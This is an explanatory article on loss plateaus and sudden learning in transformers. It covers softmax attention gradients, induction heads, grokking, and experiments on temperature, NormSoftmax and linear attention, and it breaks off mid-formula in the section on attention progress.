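# Loss plateaus and sudden learning in transformers on multi-step tasks

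## Loss plateaus, attention and two-step tasks

A loss plateau is a period in training when a neural network's error barely falls even though the network has not yet solved the task. Plateaus often appear in transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, when a task has an intermediate step that the network is never shown. The error can stay flat for hundreds of passes through the training data and then drop within a few. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, named these drops Eureka-moments. The plateau and the drop together are more commonly called abrupt learning.

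### Loss, gradient steps and seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an input, it returns a probability for every possible answer. The loss on one example is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 nats when $p = 1$, 0.69 when $p = 0.5$, and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over examples the network never trains on.

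Training repeats one operation, called a gradient step. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. The list of these rates of change, or slopes, is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. A full pass through the training data is an epoch. Because each step uses only the slopes at the current parameter values, the parameters hardly move where the slopes that matter are close to zero, even if a good solution lies some distance away.

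Training starts from random parameter values, which are determined by a number called the seed. The seed usually determines the order of the data too. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds therefore start with different parameter values, and one may leave a plateau long before the other.

### How attention works

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, below, single numbers. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one position to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

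A unit of attention is called a head. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query at position $i$ describes the information useful there, the key at position $j$ describes the information available there, and the value at $j$ is the information passed to $i$ if $i$ attends to $j$. The head then does the following:

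1. It takes the dot product of query and key, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. This is the attention score.
2. It divides each score by a number $\tau$, the temperature.
3. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores of one query into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}/\tau}}$$

4. It adds up the values in those proportions, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and a further learned matrix carries the result back into the vector at position $i$.

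The shares $a_{ij}$ are called attention weights, and the table of these weights for every pair of positions is the attention map. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

The temperature sets how peaked the attention is. If a query has four tokens to attend to, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first token gets 71% of the attention at temperature 1, 95% at temperature ½ and 35% at temperature 4. Vaswani and colleagues set the temperature to $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. They reasoned that if the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with many entries produce large scores. They suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small.

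The reason is the slope of softmax. At temperature 1, raising a token's score slightly changes its attention weight $a$ at the rate $a(1-a)$. This rate is 0.25 for a token with half of the attention and about 0.01 for a token with 99% of it. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes the case where one token takes nearly all the weight and almost no gradient remains for the others. The rate is also small for a token that receives hardly any attention, so hardly any gradient flows through that token's score to the matrices that could raise it. Both are cases of softmax saturation, in which changing an attention score hardly changes the attention weights. Saturation is one suspected cause of the plateau.

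### A two-step task, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues describe a task with a hidden step as a product of two probabilities,

$$p(y \mid x, z) \cdot p(z \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the answer and $z$ is an intermediate result. The factor $p(z \mid x)$ is the first step, finding the intermediate result from the input. The factor $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the second, finding the answer once $z$ is known. Only $y$ enters the loss. The network gets no label for $z$ and no hint that such a thing exists. They suspected that this structure lies behind many abrupt drops in ordinary language-model training too, but ordinary text is a poor place to check. Nobody knows exactly what its steps are, and a network can get many examples right without them. So they built artificial tasks in which they controlled every step.

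The simplest of these has four numbers as input, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each from 0 to 10. If exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is even, the answer is $c$. Otherwise it is $d$. For the input 4, 7, 2, 9 the answer is 2, because 4 is even and 7 is odd. For 4, 6, 2, 9 it is 9, because 4 and 6 are both even. The first step determines the hidden result $z$, which is the position to copy from, and the second step copies the number at that position. There are $11^4 = 14{,}641$ possible inputs.

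The task is small enough that we can calculate a network's loss at each stage of learning. A network that has learned nothing about the input can do no better than give each of the eleven numbers a probability of 1/11, for a loss of $\ln 11$, or 2.40 nats. A network that has learned to copy from the last two places, but not which of them to use, splits its probability evenly between $c$ and $d$. Its loss is $\ln 2$, except in the one case out of eleven where $c$ and $d$ are equal and the loss is zero. Its average loss is therefore $\frac{10}{11}\ln 2$, or 0.63 nats, and its accuracy is $\frac{1}{11} + \frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{6}{11}$.

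| What the network has learned | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the input | 2.40 | 1/11 (9%) |
| The answer is $c$ or $d$, but not which | 0.63 | about 6/11 (55%) |
| The whole task | 0 | 100% |

The middle row is the plateau. In the notation above, the network has learned $p(y \mid x, z)$ but uses a fixed guess $p(z)$ in place of $p(z \mid x)$, so it treats $c$ and $d$ as equally likely. It has to split its probability between them to reach a loss of 0.63. A network that always put all of its confidence on $c$ would have nearly the same accuracy but a far higher loss.

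The loss does not fall gradually from 0.63 to 0, partly because of the task itself. Suppose the network learns whether $a$ is even but ignores $b$. If $a$ is even, the answer is $c$ whenever $b$ is odd, which happens with probability 5/11. If $a$ is odd, the probability of $c$ is 6/11. Completing half of the hidden step therefore shifts the probability of $c$ from almost exactly 50% to about 45% or 55%, which lowers the best achievable loss by less than 0.004 nats. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes only when the network has both parities and compares them. This is true for any learner, and it explains why the loss can plateau but not how long a transformer stays on the plateau.

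The loss also plateaus at the level of a partial solution on other tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to output the sums of neighbouring numbers in a sequence (modulo 17). The first output is a copy of the first input, and the network learned it quickly while the loss on the other outputs stayed high. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions across a range of algorithmic tasks.

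### Abrupt learning, grokking and jumps between model sizes

Three patterns in the literature look alike on a graph, and people run them together.

In abrupt learning, training loss and test loss plateau and then drop at the same time. During the plateau, the network cannot solve even the examples it is training on. Gopalani and Hu showed this especially clearly by drawing a new batch of random examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorise and the two losses were practically equal.

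Grokking is a late jump in test accuracy after the network has already fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right. In grokking, training loss is already low during the wait, whereas in abrupt learning it stays high until the jump. The question about grokking is therefore why a network that already fits its data replaces one solution with another, and the question about abrupt learning is why gradient steps take so long to find any solution. Dataset size affects which pattern appears. Power and colleagues saw the long delay mostly near the smallest amount of data from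 which the network could generalise, and with more data the training and test curves ran closer together.

The third pattern is a jump between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did clearly better. Each point on such a graph is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is scale, so the graph contains no record of when during its training any one model acquired the skill. (Critics also object, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that all-or-nothing scoring can produce such jumps by itself.)

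Jumps in ability with model size and jumps during training may still be related. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes with ten seeds each. On a task of continuing a repeated string, the probability of the right token jumped abruptly within a run, at a time that varied from seed to seed. The jump came earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models had not by the last checkpoint. An apparent size threshold could therefore partly reflect when training stopped, because a small model that would have jumped later is counted as lacking the ability if every run ends after the same number of steps. The checkpoints end too early to show whether the small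 models that failed would have succeeded with more training.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of abrupt learning in real language models involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head raises the probability of C.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends one position back and records at each position which token came before it. In the example, the position that holds C now also records that B came just before. The second, the induction head, attends from the final B to the position with that record and copies C. The previous-token head has to act first because it creates the key that the induction head matches. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore count the learning of induction heads among their multi-step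 tasks.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported that induction heads form suddenly. In models of many sizes, they appeared early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models also became much better at using long contexts in that window. The gap between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. The overall training loss showed a visible bump, even though it averages over many other skills. Models with a single layer, where one head cannot use another's output, never formed induction heads or showed the bump.

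Two changes happening at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially for the large models, which the researchers observed at only 15 points in training. They therefore also changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the token before it, which means the network doesn't have to learn the previous-token step. With this change, one-layer models acquired the skill, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For small models, this is good evidence that the need to build one head on another holds the skill back. The researchers themselves rated the evidence for large models as weak.

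Two questions remain. The first is what causes the plateau. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to softmax and the small gradients it lets through. Gopalani and Hu attribute it to the slow learning of the attention map, regardless of which function computes the map. On a third view, the attention scores and the parameters that use the attended information each get little useful gradient until the other has improved. These accounts imply different remedies and, in places, different curves. The second question is whether anyone can predict when the plateau will end, either from a run's settings before it starts or from changes inside the network while the loss is still flat. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that this matters for safety because, if a little more training can bring a new capability,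 tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

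## The case that softmax causes the plateau

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a transformer stays on the plateau because softmax passes too little gradient to the matrices that determine where attention goes. Most of their evidence comes from an image task that let them check where the network was failing.

### The image task

Each image has four quarters. The top-left and bottom-right quarters each hold a handwritten digit, either 1 or 2, and the other two each hold a picture of a garment from one of ten classes. The correct answer is the class of the top-right garment if the digits match and the class of the bottom-left garment if they differ. The hidden result is which garment to classify, and the training signal contains only that garment's class.

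A network that recognises every garment but picks one of the two at random gets 55% right. It picks the right garment half the time, and in a tenth of the remaining cases both garments belong to the same class, so its answer is still correct. Hoffmann and colleagues counted a run as a success once its accuracy on unseen images passed 70%, which a network cannot reach without comparing the digits.

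The experiment used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. It had seven layers with four attention heads each, and each query and key had 64 entries, so the default temperature was $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Seven of ten runs succeeded within 300 epochs, at epoch 207 on average. A ResNet of similar size, an image network without attention, succeeded in all ten runs at about epoch 3. The images therefore contain enough signal to learn the comparison quickly, so the delay has something to do with the transformer.

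Another experiment tested whether the network on the plateau uses a fixed guess $p(z)$ about which garment matters. The top-right garment was the correct answer in 65% of images instead of half. The transformer first learned to pick that garment every time, and its accuracy on the plateau was higher.

### Finding where the network fails

A network could fail this task because it cannot distinguish a 1 from a 2, because it loses that information as it passes through the layers, or because it never combines the two digits. Hoffmann and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish between these explanations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether a given fact can be read from them.

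In a network that never left the plateau, probes could decode the class of each digit from every layer. Attention heads in deeper layers filtered out some of this information, but the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, restored it. Probes could not decode which garment was the right one. The network had information about both digits but did not combine it. In a network that had solved the task, probes could decode the right location from every layer.

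The attention maps support the same conclusion. In the stuck network, the early layers gave nearly all their attention to the garments and almost none to the digits. In the successful network, early layers attended to the digits and later layers attended mostly to the correct garment.

These comparisons have weaknesses. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. The successful network also ran at a lower temperature, which changes attention maps on its own. And a network that doesn't compare the digits gains nothing by attending to them, so the maps might show a result of the failure instead of its cause.

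Other, more ordinary factors explained little. Changing the number of layers, the number of heads or the width of the network had no consistent effect. A model with six heads and four layers succeeded in all four runs, but the same design failed on a harder version of the task. With ten times the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and can speed up grokking, five of ten runs succeeded. With a longer warmup, the opening period in which training steps gradually get larger, eight of ten runs succeeded, but no earlier.

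### The gradient of an attention score

The argument about softmax depends on how much gradient reaches an attention score. We derive this following *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025). A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output.

1. Raising the weight $a_{ij}$ slightly adds a little more of $v_j$ to the output. The loss therefore changes at the rate $b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$. If $b_{ij}$ is negative, more of token $j$ would lower the loss.
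2. The network can only change weights by changing scores, and a change in one score moves every weight in the row, because the weights must sum to 1. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, a_{ij}(\delta_{jk} - a_{ik})$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Token $k$ gains attention, and the other tokens lose it in proportion to what they had.

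3. Multiplying the two rates and adding over all tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}} = \frac{a_{ik}}{\tau}\Big(b_{ik} - \sum_j a_{ij} b_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket compares token $k$ with the average of what the head currently attends to. Gradient steps raise the scores of tokens better than this average and lower the scores of the rest. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same rule with a temperature.

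The average includes token $k$ itself. Taking it out shows the effect of softmax more clearly. If $\bar b$ is the average over the other tokens only, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\; a_{ik}(1 - a_{ik})\;(b_{ik} - \bar b)$$

Suppose that token $k$ is useful, so that shifting attention to it from the others would lower the loss at a rate of 1 ($b_{ik} - \bar b = -1$). The size of the gradient on its score is then:

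| Attention weight of the token | Temperature 8 | Temperature 1 | Temperature ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The token is equally useful in every row, but its score gets about 1/250 as much gradient when it has 0.1% or 99.9% of the attention as when it has 50%.

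The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the scores, so all of their gradient passes through this bottleneck in the softmax. The gradient of the value matrix $W_V$ avoids it. That gradient comes from $\partial L / \partial v_j = \sum_i a_{ij} u_i$, which contains the attention weight $a_{ij}$ but no factor $1 - a_{ij}$ and no comparison with an average.

Softmax accounts for only part of the formula, however. The factor $b_{ik} - \bar b$ depends on the values and on what the rest of the network does with them. If later layers cannot yet use a digit, attending to it barely lowers the loss, so its score gets little gradient whatever its attention weight.

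### The measured gap, and why a higher learning rate doesn't close it

Hoffmann and colleagues measured these gradients during training. In the first layer of the default network, the gradients for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were roughly three to ten times smaller than those for $W_V$. At lower temperatures the gap was much narrower, especially before the jump in accuracy.

They also mapped which parts of the image these signals came from at epoch 50. The maps show how strongly the attention output responds to each token's key, as a stand-in for the gradient of the loss. In the default network, most of the signal for the keys came from the two garments and little from the digits. So the weak signal that reaches $W_K$ mostly helps the network attend to garments, which it can already do.

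Raising the learning rate, the number that sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient, is not a reliable remedy because it scales the updates to all the parameters. Steps long enough for the digit part of $W_K$ would be far too long for $W_V$, and the garment part of $W_K$ would grow by the same factor as the digit part. The default network succeeded in only 4 of 36 runs across nine learning-rate schedules, whose peaks covered a hundredfold range.

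The runs used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. A matrix with consistently small gradients therefore gets larger steps than those gradients alone would produce. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, suggested that this is one reason why optimisers of this type do well on transformers. AdamW should already make up for much of a steady gap in gradient size between $W_K$ and $W_V$. It can't do the same for the imbalance between digits and garments, which looks like the stronger part of the argument, because both contribute gradients to the same parameters in $W_K$.

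### Too little attention on the digits

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the plateau to what they call "local uniform attention", in which the attention weights on the digits are both small and even. Their claim is close to the opposite of what "softmax saturation" might suggest, which is that the network locked onto one token too firmly. The vast majority of attention weights in the default network were very small throughout training, and the few large ones were on the garments. The digits correspond to the top row of the table above.

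The other extreme is called attention entropy collapse. The entropy of a row of attention weights is $-\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$. It is 5.3 nats if a query spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens and 0 if one token gets everything. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that very low entropy accompanies oscillating or diverging loss. To test for causation, they cut the temperature to a tenth of its value partway through training an image classifier. Doing this at epoch 10, during warmup, brought the entropy to nearly zero and made training unstable. The network recovered when they did it at epoch 50, but ended with lower accuracy.

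So the same change that helps Hoffmann and colleagues' network can harm another one. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite Zhai and colleagues for the claim that over-peaked attention causes vanishing gradients, but Zhai and colleagues write that entropy collapse tends to come with high gradient norms. The two claims can be roughly reconciled, because a small softmax slope is only one factor in the gradient of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The gradient for a query also contains the key vectors, which can be very long by the time attention collapses. According to *QUEST* (2026), longer keys can cause the related queries to grow as well, which drives the scores up further, while tokens with short keys contribute less and less to the updates.

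Zhai and colleagues reduced collapse by rescaling each weight matrix so that a single learned number controls its largest stretching factor. In a small test, all eight settings converged with this change, while seven of the eight diverged without it. *TQL* (2026) reports that this method also reduced collapse in transformers that estimate future reward in reinforcement learning, as did normalising queries and keys.

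Is evenly spread attention really so bad for gradients? The literature that Hoffmann and colleagues draw on is more qualified than their summary of it. Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ vanish if attention is uniform and, in addition, every token carries the same vector. Under uniform attention they also derived the expected squared size of the output's derivative for random tokens with $d$ entries of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ between tokens. For a sequence of $n$ tokens it is

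$$d^2\,(1 + \rho(n-1)) \ \text{ for } W_V, \qquad \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho)^2\, d\,(n+d) \ \text{ for } W_Q$$

For 200 uncorrelated tokens with 256 entries each, the typical derivative for $W_Q$ is about 1.3 times as large as the one for $W_V$. If the tokens have a correlation of 0.5, the derivative for $W_Q$ is about 15 times smaller than the one for $W_V$. Attention is uniform in both cases, so the gap comes from the similarity of the tokens. Token similarity could also explain some of the gap in the image task.

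Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, adds a different qualification. Emadi measured how much attention a head can move if all of its scores change together, and proved that the maximum is $\theta/\tau$, where

$$\theta = 4 \max_S\; p(S)\,(1 - p(S))$$

and $p(S)$ is the total attention on a group of tokens $S$. This is largest when some group holds exactly half of the attention. A uniform row has $\theta$ at or very near its maximum of 1, and a row with all its attention on one token has $\theta = 0$. A uniform row is thus not saturated as a whole, even though each single score in it has little effect.

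A change to $W_K$ can raise the scores of all the digit patches at once. At temperature 1, their combined share of attention $p$ then grows at the rate $p(1-p)$ per unit increase in score, however it is divided among them. This rate is 0.25 if they receive half of the attention, but about 0.02 if they receive 2%. Softmax can therefore explain the plateau only if the digit patches together receive little attention. The attention maps suggest that they do, since the garments get most of it.

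Near-uniform attention at the start of training doesn't necessarily prevent a network from learning either. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) derived a threshold for the size of the initial query and key weights. Below it, in the limit of very long sequences, attention starts out uniform and the query and key gradients vanish. Above it, attention concentrates on a few random tokens. Yet when they trained a transformer with one attention layer to fill in missing words in short stories, training worked well with small initial weights and collapsed with large ones.

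### Changing the temperature

If thin attention on the digits causes the plateau, sharper attention should shorten it. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The simplest change was to lower the softmax temperature from its default of 8 to ⅓. Two tokens whose scores differ by 1 get attention in the ratio 1.13 to 1 at temperature 8, and 20 to 1 at temperature ⅓. Small differences in score therefore produce large differences in attention at the lower temperature, so some digit patches get a substantial share early in training. From the same starting attention weights, a small change in score also changes the weights 24 times as much.

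A temperature that low could push the network towards collapse later. A variant called Heat Treatment starts the temperature at ⅓ and raises it to 8 over the first half of training. Attention starts out narrow, and the rising temperature pushes it to broaden.

NormSoftmax sets the temperature automatically. Jiang, Gu and Pan (2023), in *NormSoftmax*, proposed it to steady the early phase of training in general. It replaces the fixed divisor by

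$$\min(\sigma,\ \tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by 8 shrinks it to 0.06, which makes attention almost uniform. Dividing by 0.5 brings it up to 1. If the scores already vary by more than $\tau$, nothing changes. Hoffmann and colleagues applied this separately to each image, head and layer. For the vision transformer they used the variance in place of the standard deviation because it worked better, so in this example they would divide by 0.25.

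Finally, they kept softmax and rescaled the gradients of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in each layer to a common size, to test whether the difference in gradient size between these matrices fully explains the plateau.

The table shows the main comparison and two harder tests. The first test runs each method on nine learning-rate schedules with four seeds each. The second, called the No position task, randomly swaps the digit and the garment within each row, so the network has to find the digits by their appearance.

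| Method | Successful runs | Average epoch of success | Successes over nine schedules | Successes without fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (temperature 8) | 7/10 | 207 | 4/36 | 0/4 |
| Longer warmup | 8/10 | 206 | 14/36 | 1/4 |
| Temperature 13.3 | 6/10 | 181 | – | – |
| Temperature 40 | 3/10 | 175 | – | – |
| Temperature ⅓ | 10/10 | 67 | 20/36 | 1/4 |
| Rising from ⅓ to 8 | 10/10 | 74 | 25/36 | 1/4 |
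| NormSoftmax | 10/10 | 28 | 36/36 | 3/4 |
| Gradient rescaling | 10/10 | 119 | 5/36 | 0/4 |

The average epoch includes only the runs that succeeded. Three of the ten default runs failed, so the average of 207 makes the default look better than it was. The average of 175 for temperature 40 is based on only the three runs that happened to succeed.

NormSoftmax's ten successes against the default's seven are weak evidence by themselves. If three failures fell at random among twenty runs, all three would land in the default group about one time in ten. The timing and the test with 36 runs, where NormSoftmax never failed and the default nearly always did, are far more convincing. The default's 7 out of 10 is also on the high side, because Hoffmann and colleagues first picked the schedule that worked best for each method.

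Success was rarer at higher temperatures, and it became more common and came earlier as the temperature was lowered. The softmax account predicts this pattern, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude from it that local uniform attention is the main cause. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate softmax. Going from temperature 8 to ⅓ multiplies the input to softmax by 24, which has the same immediate effect as starting with query and key matrices that are each about five times larger. That should also help if the attention map simply learns too slowly, as Gopalani and Hu think. Softmax also isn't a hindrance on every task. In experiments in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025), heads with softmax found the relevant positions faster than heads with linear attention.

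The failure of gradient rescaling is the most informative. Rescaling worked in all ten runs of the main task, but it was very sensitive to the learning rate and never worked when the positions varied. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that it equalises the matrices but does not correct the imbalance between digits and garments. This fits the point about AdamW, which already compensates for most of a constant difference in scale. It is less clear why rescaling helped on the main task at all. Perhaps it helped because the scaling factor changed from step to step.

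The test without fixed positions is too small to distinguish one success in four from none, and the researchers did not tune the temperatures for it. NormSoftmax did best, but its three successes came late, at epoch 229 on average.

### Easier tasks, harder tasks and longer runs

Hoffmann and colleagues built further image tasks with different first steps, and the length of the plateau varied widely between them. When the network had to check whether two garments were in the same column, the default succeeded in all four runs, at epoch 14 on average. When the network had to compare the colours of two digits, the default also succeeded in every run, but at epoch 92, which NormSoftmax reduced to 8. In Digit grouping, the network had to work out whether two digits from 1 to 4 were both below 3 or both not. The default, temperature ⅓ and NormSoftmax each failed in all four runs of this task.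 The researchers conjecture that the difficulty of the first step, particularly how easily the network can access the features it needs, plays a major role in when the jump comes and whether it comes at all.

One of these tasks is hard to explain with either the conjecture or the softmax account. The network again had to compare two digits, each a 1 or a 2. If they matched, it had to name the class of the top-right garment, and if they differed, the garment's colour. The default network learned this in all four runs, by epoch 12 on average. With temperature ⅓, the network was slower, at epoch 21. The digits were as hard to compare as in the main task and the softmax was the same, yet there was hardly any plateau. Here the hidden result determines which property of one garment to report, whereas in the main task it determines where to look. This difference may be why the main task is slow,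 but the experiments don't settle it.

Softmax also doesn't block learning completely. When Hoffmann and colleagues extended the default training from 300 to 3,000 epochs, all four seeds succeeded on every learning-rate schedule. The gradients on the plateau are small but not zero, so the model can still learn given enough steps.

The plateau doesn't depend on image data or a deep network. It also appeared when a single-layer transformer was trained on the four-number parity task, which has no images to interpret. Training used 30% of the possible inputs and ran for 10,000 epochs with five seeds. The default softmax solved the task in three runs, the rising temperature in four and NormSoftmax in all five. Both changes shortened the plateau, but five seeds are too few to rank the methods. Some of the NormSoftmax runs became unstable for a while after the jump.

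### Tests on real data

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested NormSoftmax on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, which they trained on Wikipedia text. With standard softmax, the loss leveled off early and then dropped sharply. They suspect that the model first learns how common each word is and then learns to use the context. With NormSoftmax, the drop came earlier.

They also trained GPT-2, another language model, on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model saw a series of labelled characters and had to label a final character. It could memorise each character's label or look up a matching character earlier in the series, but only looking up works for characters not seen in training. On those characters, NormSoftmax raised the average accuracy over four seeds. One of the default runs shown had little or no jump, while every NormSoftmax run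 shown had a clear one.

These results show that NormSoftmax is useful outside the artificial tasks. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody measured whether some hidden step in Wikipedia text received too little attention, as the digits did. NormSoftmax also speeds up training where there is no known plateau. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After 100 epochs it reached 72.0% accuracy with NormSoftmax and 71.4% without it, but after 300 epochs both versions were at 75.9%. In machine translation, NormSoftmax also led early and tied at the end. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain hidden steps too, which is possible but hard to check.

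They acknowledge that their analysis assumes their findings on synthetic tasks hold for real ones. They also concede that very long training, which worked every time on the main image task, helps little in practice, because nobody knows how many hidden steps a real task has and the jumps are hard to predict.

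## The case that learning where to attend is slow under any attention

Gopalani and Hu (NeurIPS 2025) removed softmax from a transformer and the loss still plateaued, which suggests that small softmax gradients are not the whole cause. They attribute the plateau to slow learning of the attention map.

### A plateau without softmax

Their main task, the sums of neighbouring numbers described earlier, is called the moving-window sum. The network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator, and then outputs 16 numbers of its own:

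$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

Mod 17 means subtracting 17 from any sum of 17 or more. With five numbers instead of 16, the input 5, 14, 9, 9, 3 gives the output 5, 2, 6, 1, 12. The second output is 2 because 5 + 14 = 19 and 19 − 17 = 2.

The training signal contains the sums but doesn't show which inputs go into them, so the network has to find the right pair for each output. The positions of each pair are the same in every sequence, unlike in Hoffmann and colleagues' image task, where the place to look depended on what the digits were.

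The network has one layer with one head, and it uses linear attention. The head skips softmax and takes the attention scores themselves as the entries of the attention map:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

These entries can be negative and need not sum to 1. The gradient on a score is now

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = b_{ij}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is, as before, the rate at which the loss changes when the output takes in more of token $j$. The factor $a(1-a)$ has gone. A useful token that the head ignores gets as much gradient on its score as an equally useful token with a large share of the attention, so softmax saturation cannot occur. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention for this reason.

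Without softmax, the loss still barely fell between about step 50 and step 150, and then it dropped sharply. The plateau was longer with softmax attention on the same task, so softmax may well lengthen a plateau, but it isn't necessary for one. This plateau of roughly a hundred steps is also far shorter than the wait on the image task, where the default transformer needed about 200 passes through a whole dataset. Whatever causes the short plateau may therefore not fully explain the long one.

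Some of the plateau comes from the task itself, as it did with the two parities. Without any information about the inputs, a network can get its loss on a sum down to 2.83 nats. If it reads one of the two right inputs, it can rule out only one value of the sum, because the other input is never 0. The remaining sixteen values are equally likely, so the loss is $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. Finding one input therefore lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, and nearly all of the remaining reduction comes from finding both and adding them.

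### Repeated outputs and parallel vectors

The network gets the first output right early, but during the plateau it mostly repeats the same number for the rest. Gopalani and Hu call this repetition bias and measure it as the share of outputs that equal the next output. In the network's answers, this share was low before training and rose to about 80% within the first 50 steps, compared with about 6% in correct answers.

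Something similar happens inside the network. Early in training, the final vectors at different output positions, excluding the first, come to point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises to about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It too was absent at the start, so training produces it.

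The collapse happens at the attention layer. The vectors leaving the layer become parallel and much longer, as would happen if the head added nearly the same large vector at every output position. The vectors entering it do not become parallel. A later normalisation step removes differences in length, so nearly parallel vectors give nearly the same prediction, which explains the repeated number.

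The repetition may be less strange than it looks, because a network that hasn't learned the task could produce it. Gopalani and Hu generated outputs by always taking the most probable token. Of the 17 possible sums, 0 is slightly more common than the others, with probability 16/256 against 15/256 for each of the rest. A network that had learned only these frequencies would output 0 at every position and score 100% for repetition.

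Another possibility is that the network picks up repeats from the training data and exaggerates them. The prefix-sum task tests this. Each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17, and no input is 0, so consecutive outputs always differ. The network did not learn to repeat a token back to back, but early in training its outputs still consisted of a few recurring tokens, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. The bias toward repetition therefore does not depend on repeats in the data.

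Gopalani and Hu's explanation is that repetitive sequences are easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step brought the cosine similarity to about 0.5. This task also requires attention to a particular token, but the network learned where to attend quickly, presumably because every output position must attend to the same token.

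### Progress in the attention map

After the drop, the attention map of the moving-window network is easy to read, since each output attends to the inputs it needs. Before the drop, there is no such pattern. To follow the change, Gopalani and Hu define an attention progress measure. Let $\Omega$ be the set of correct pairs, each made up of an output position and an input it needs, and let $A_{ij}$ be the entries of the attention map. Then

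$$\text{progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

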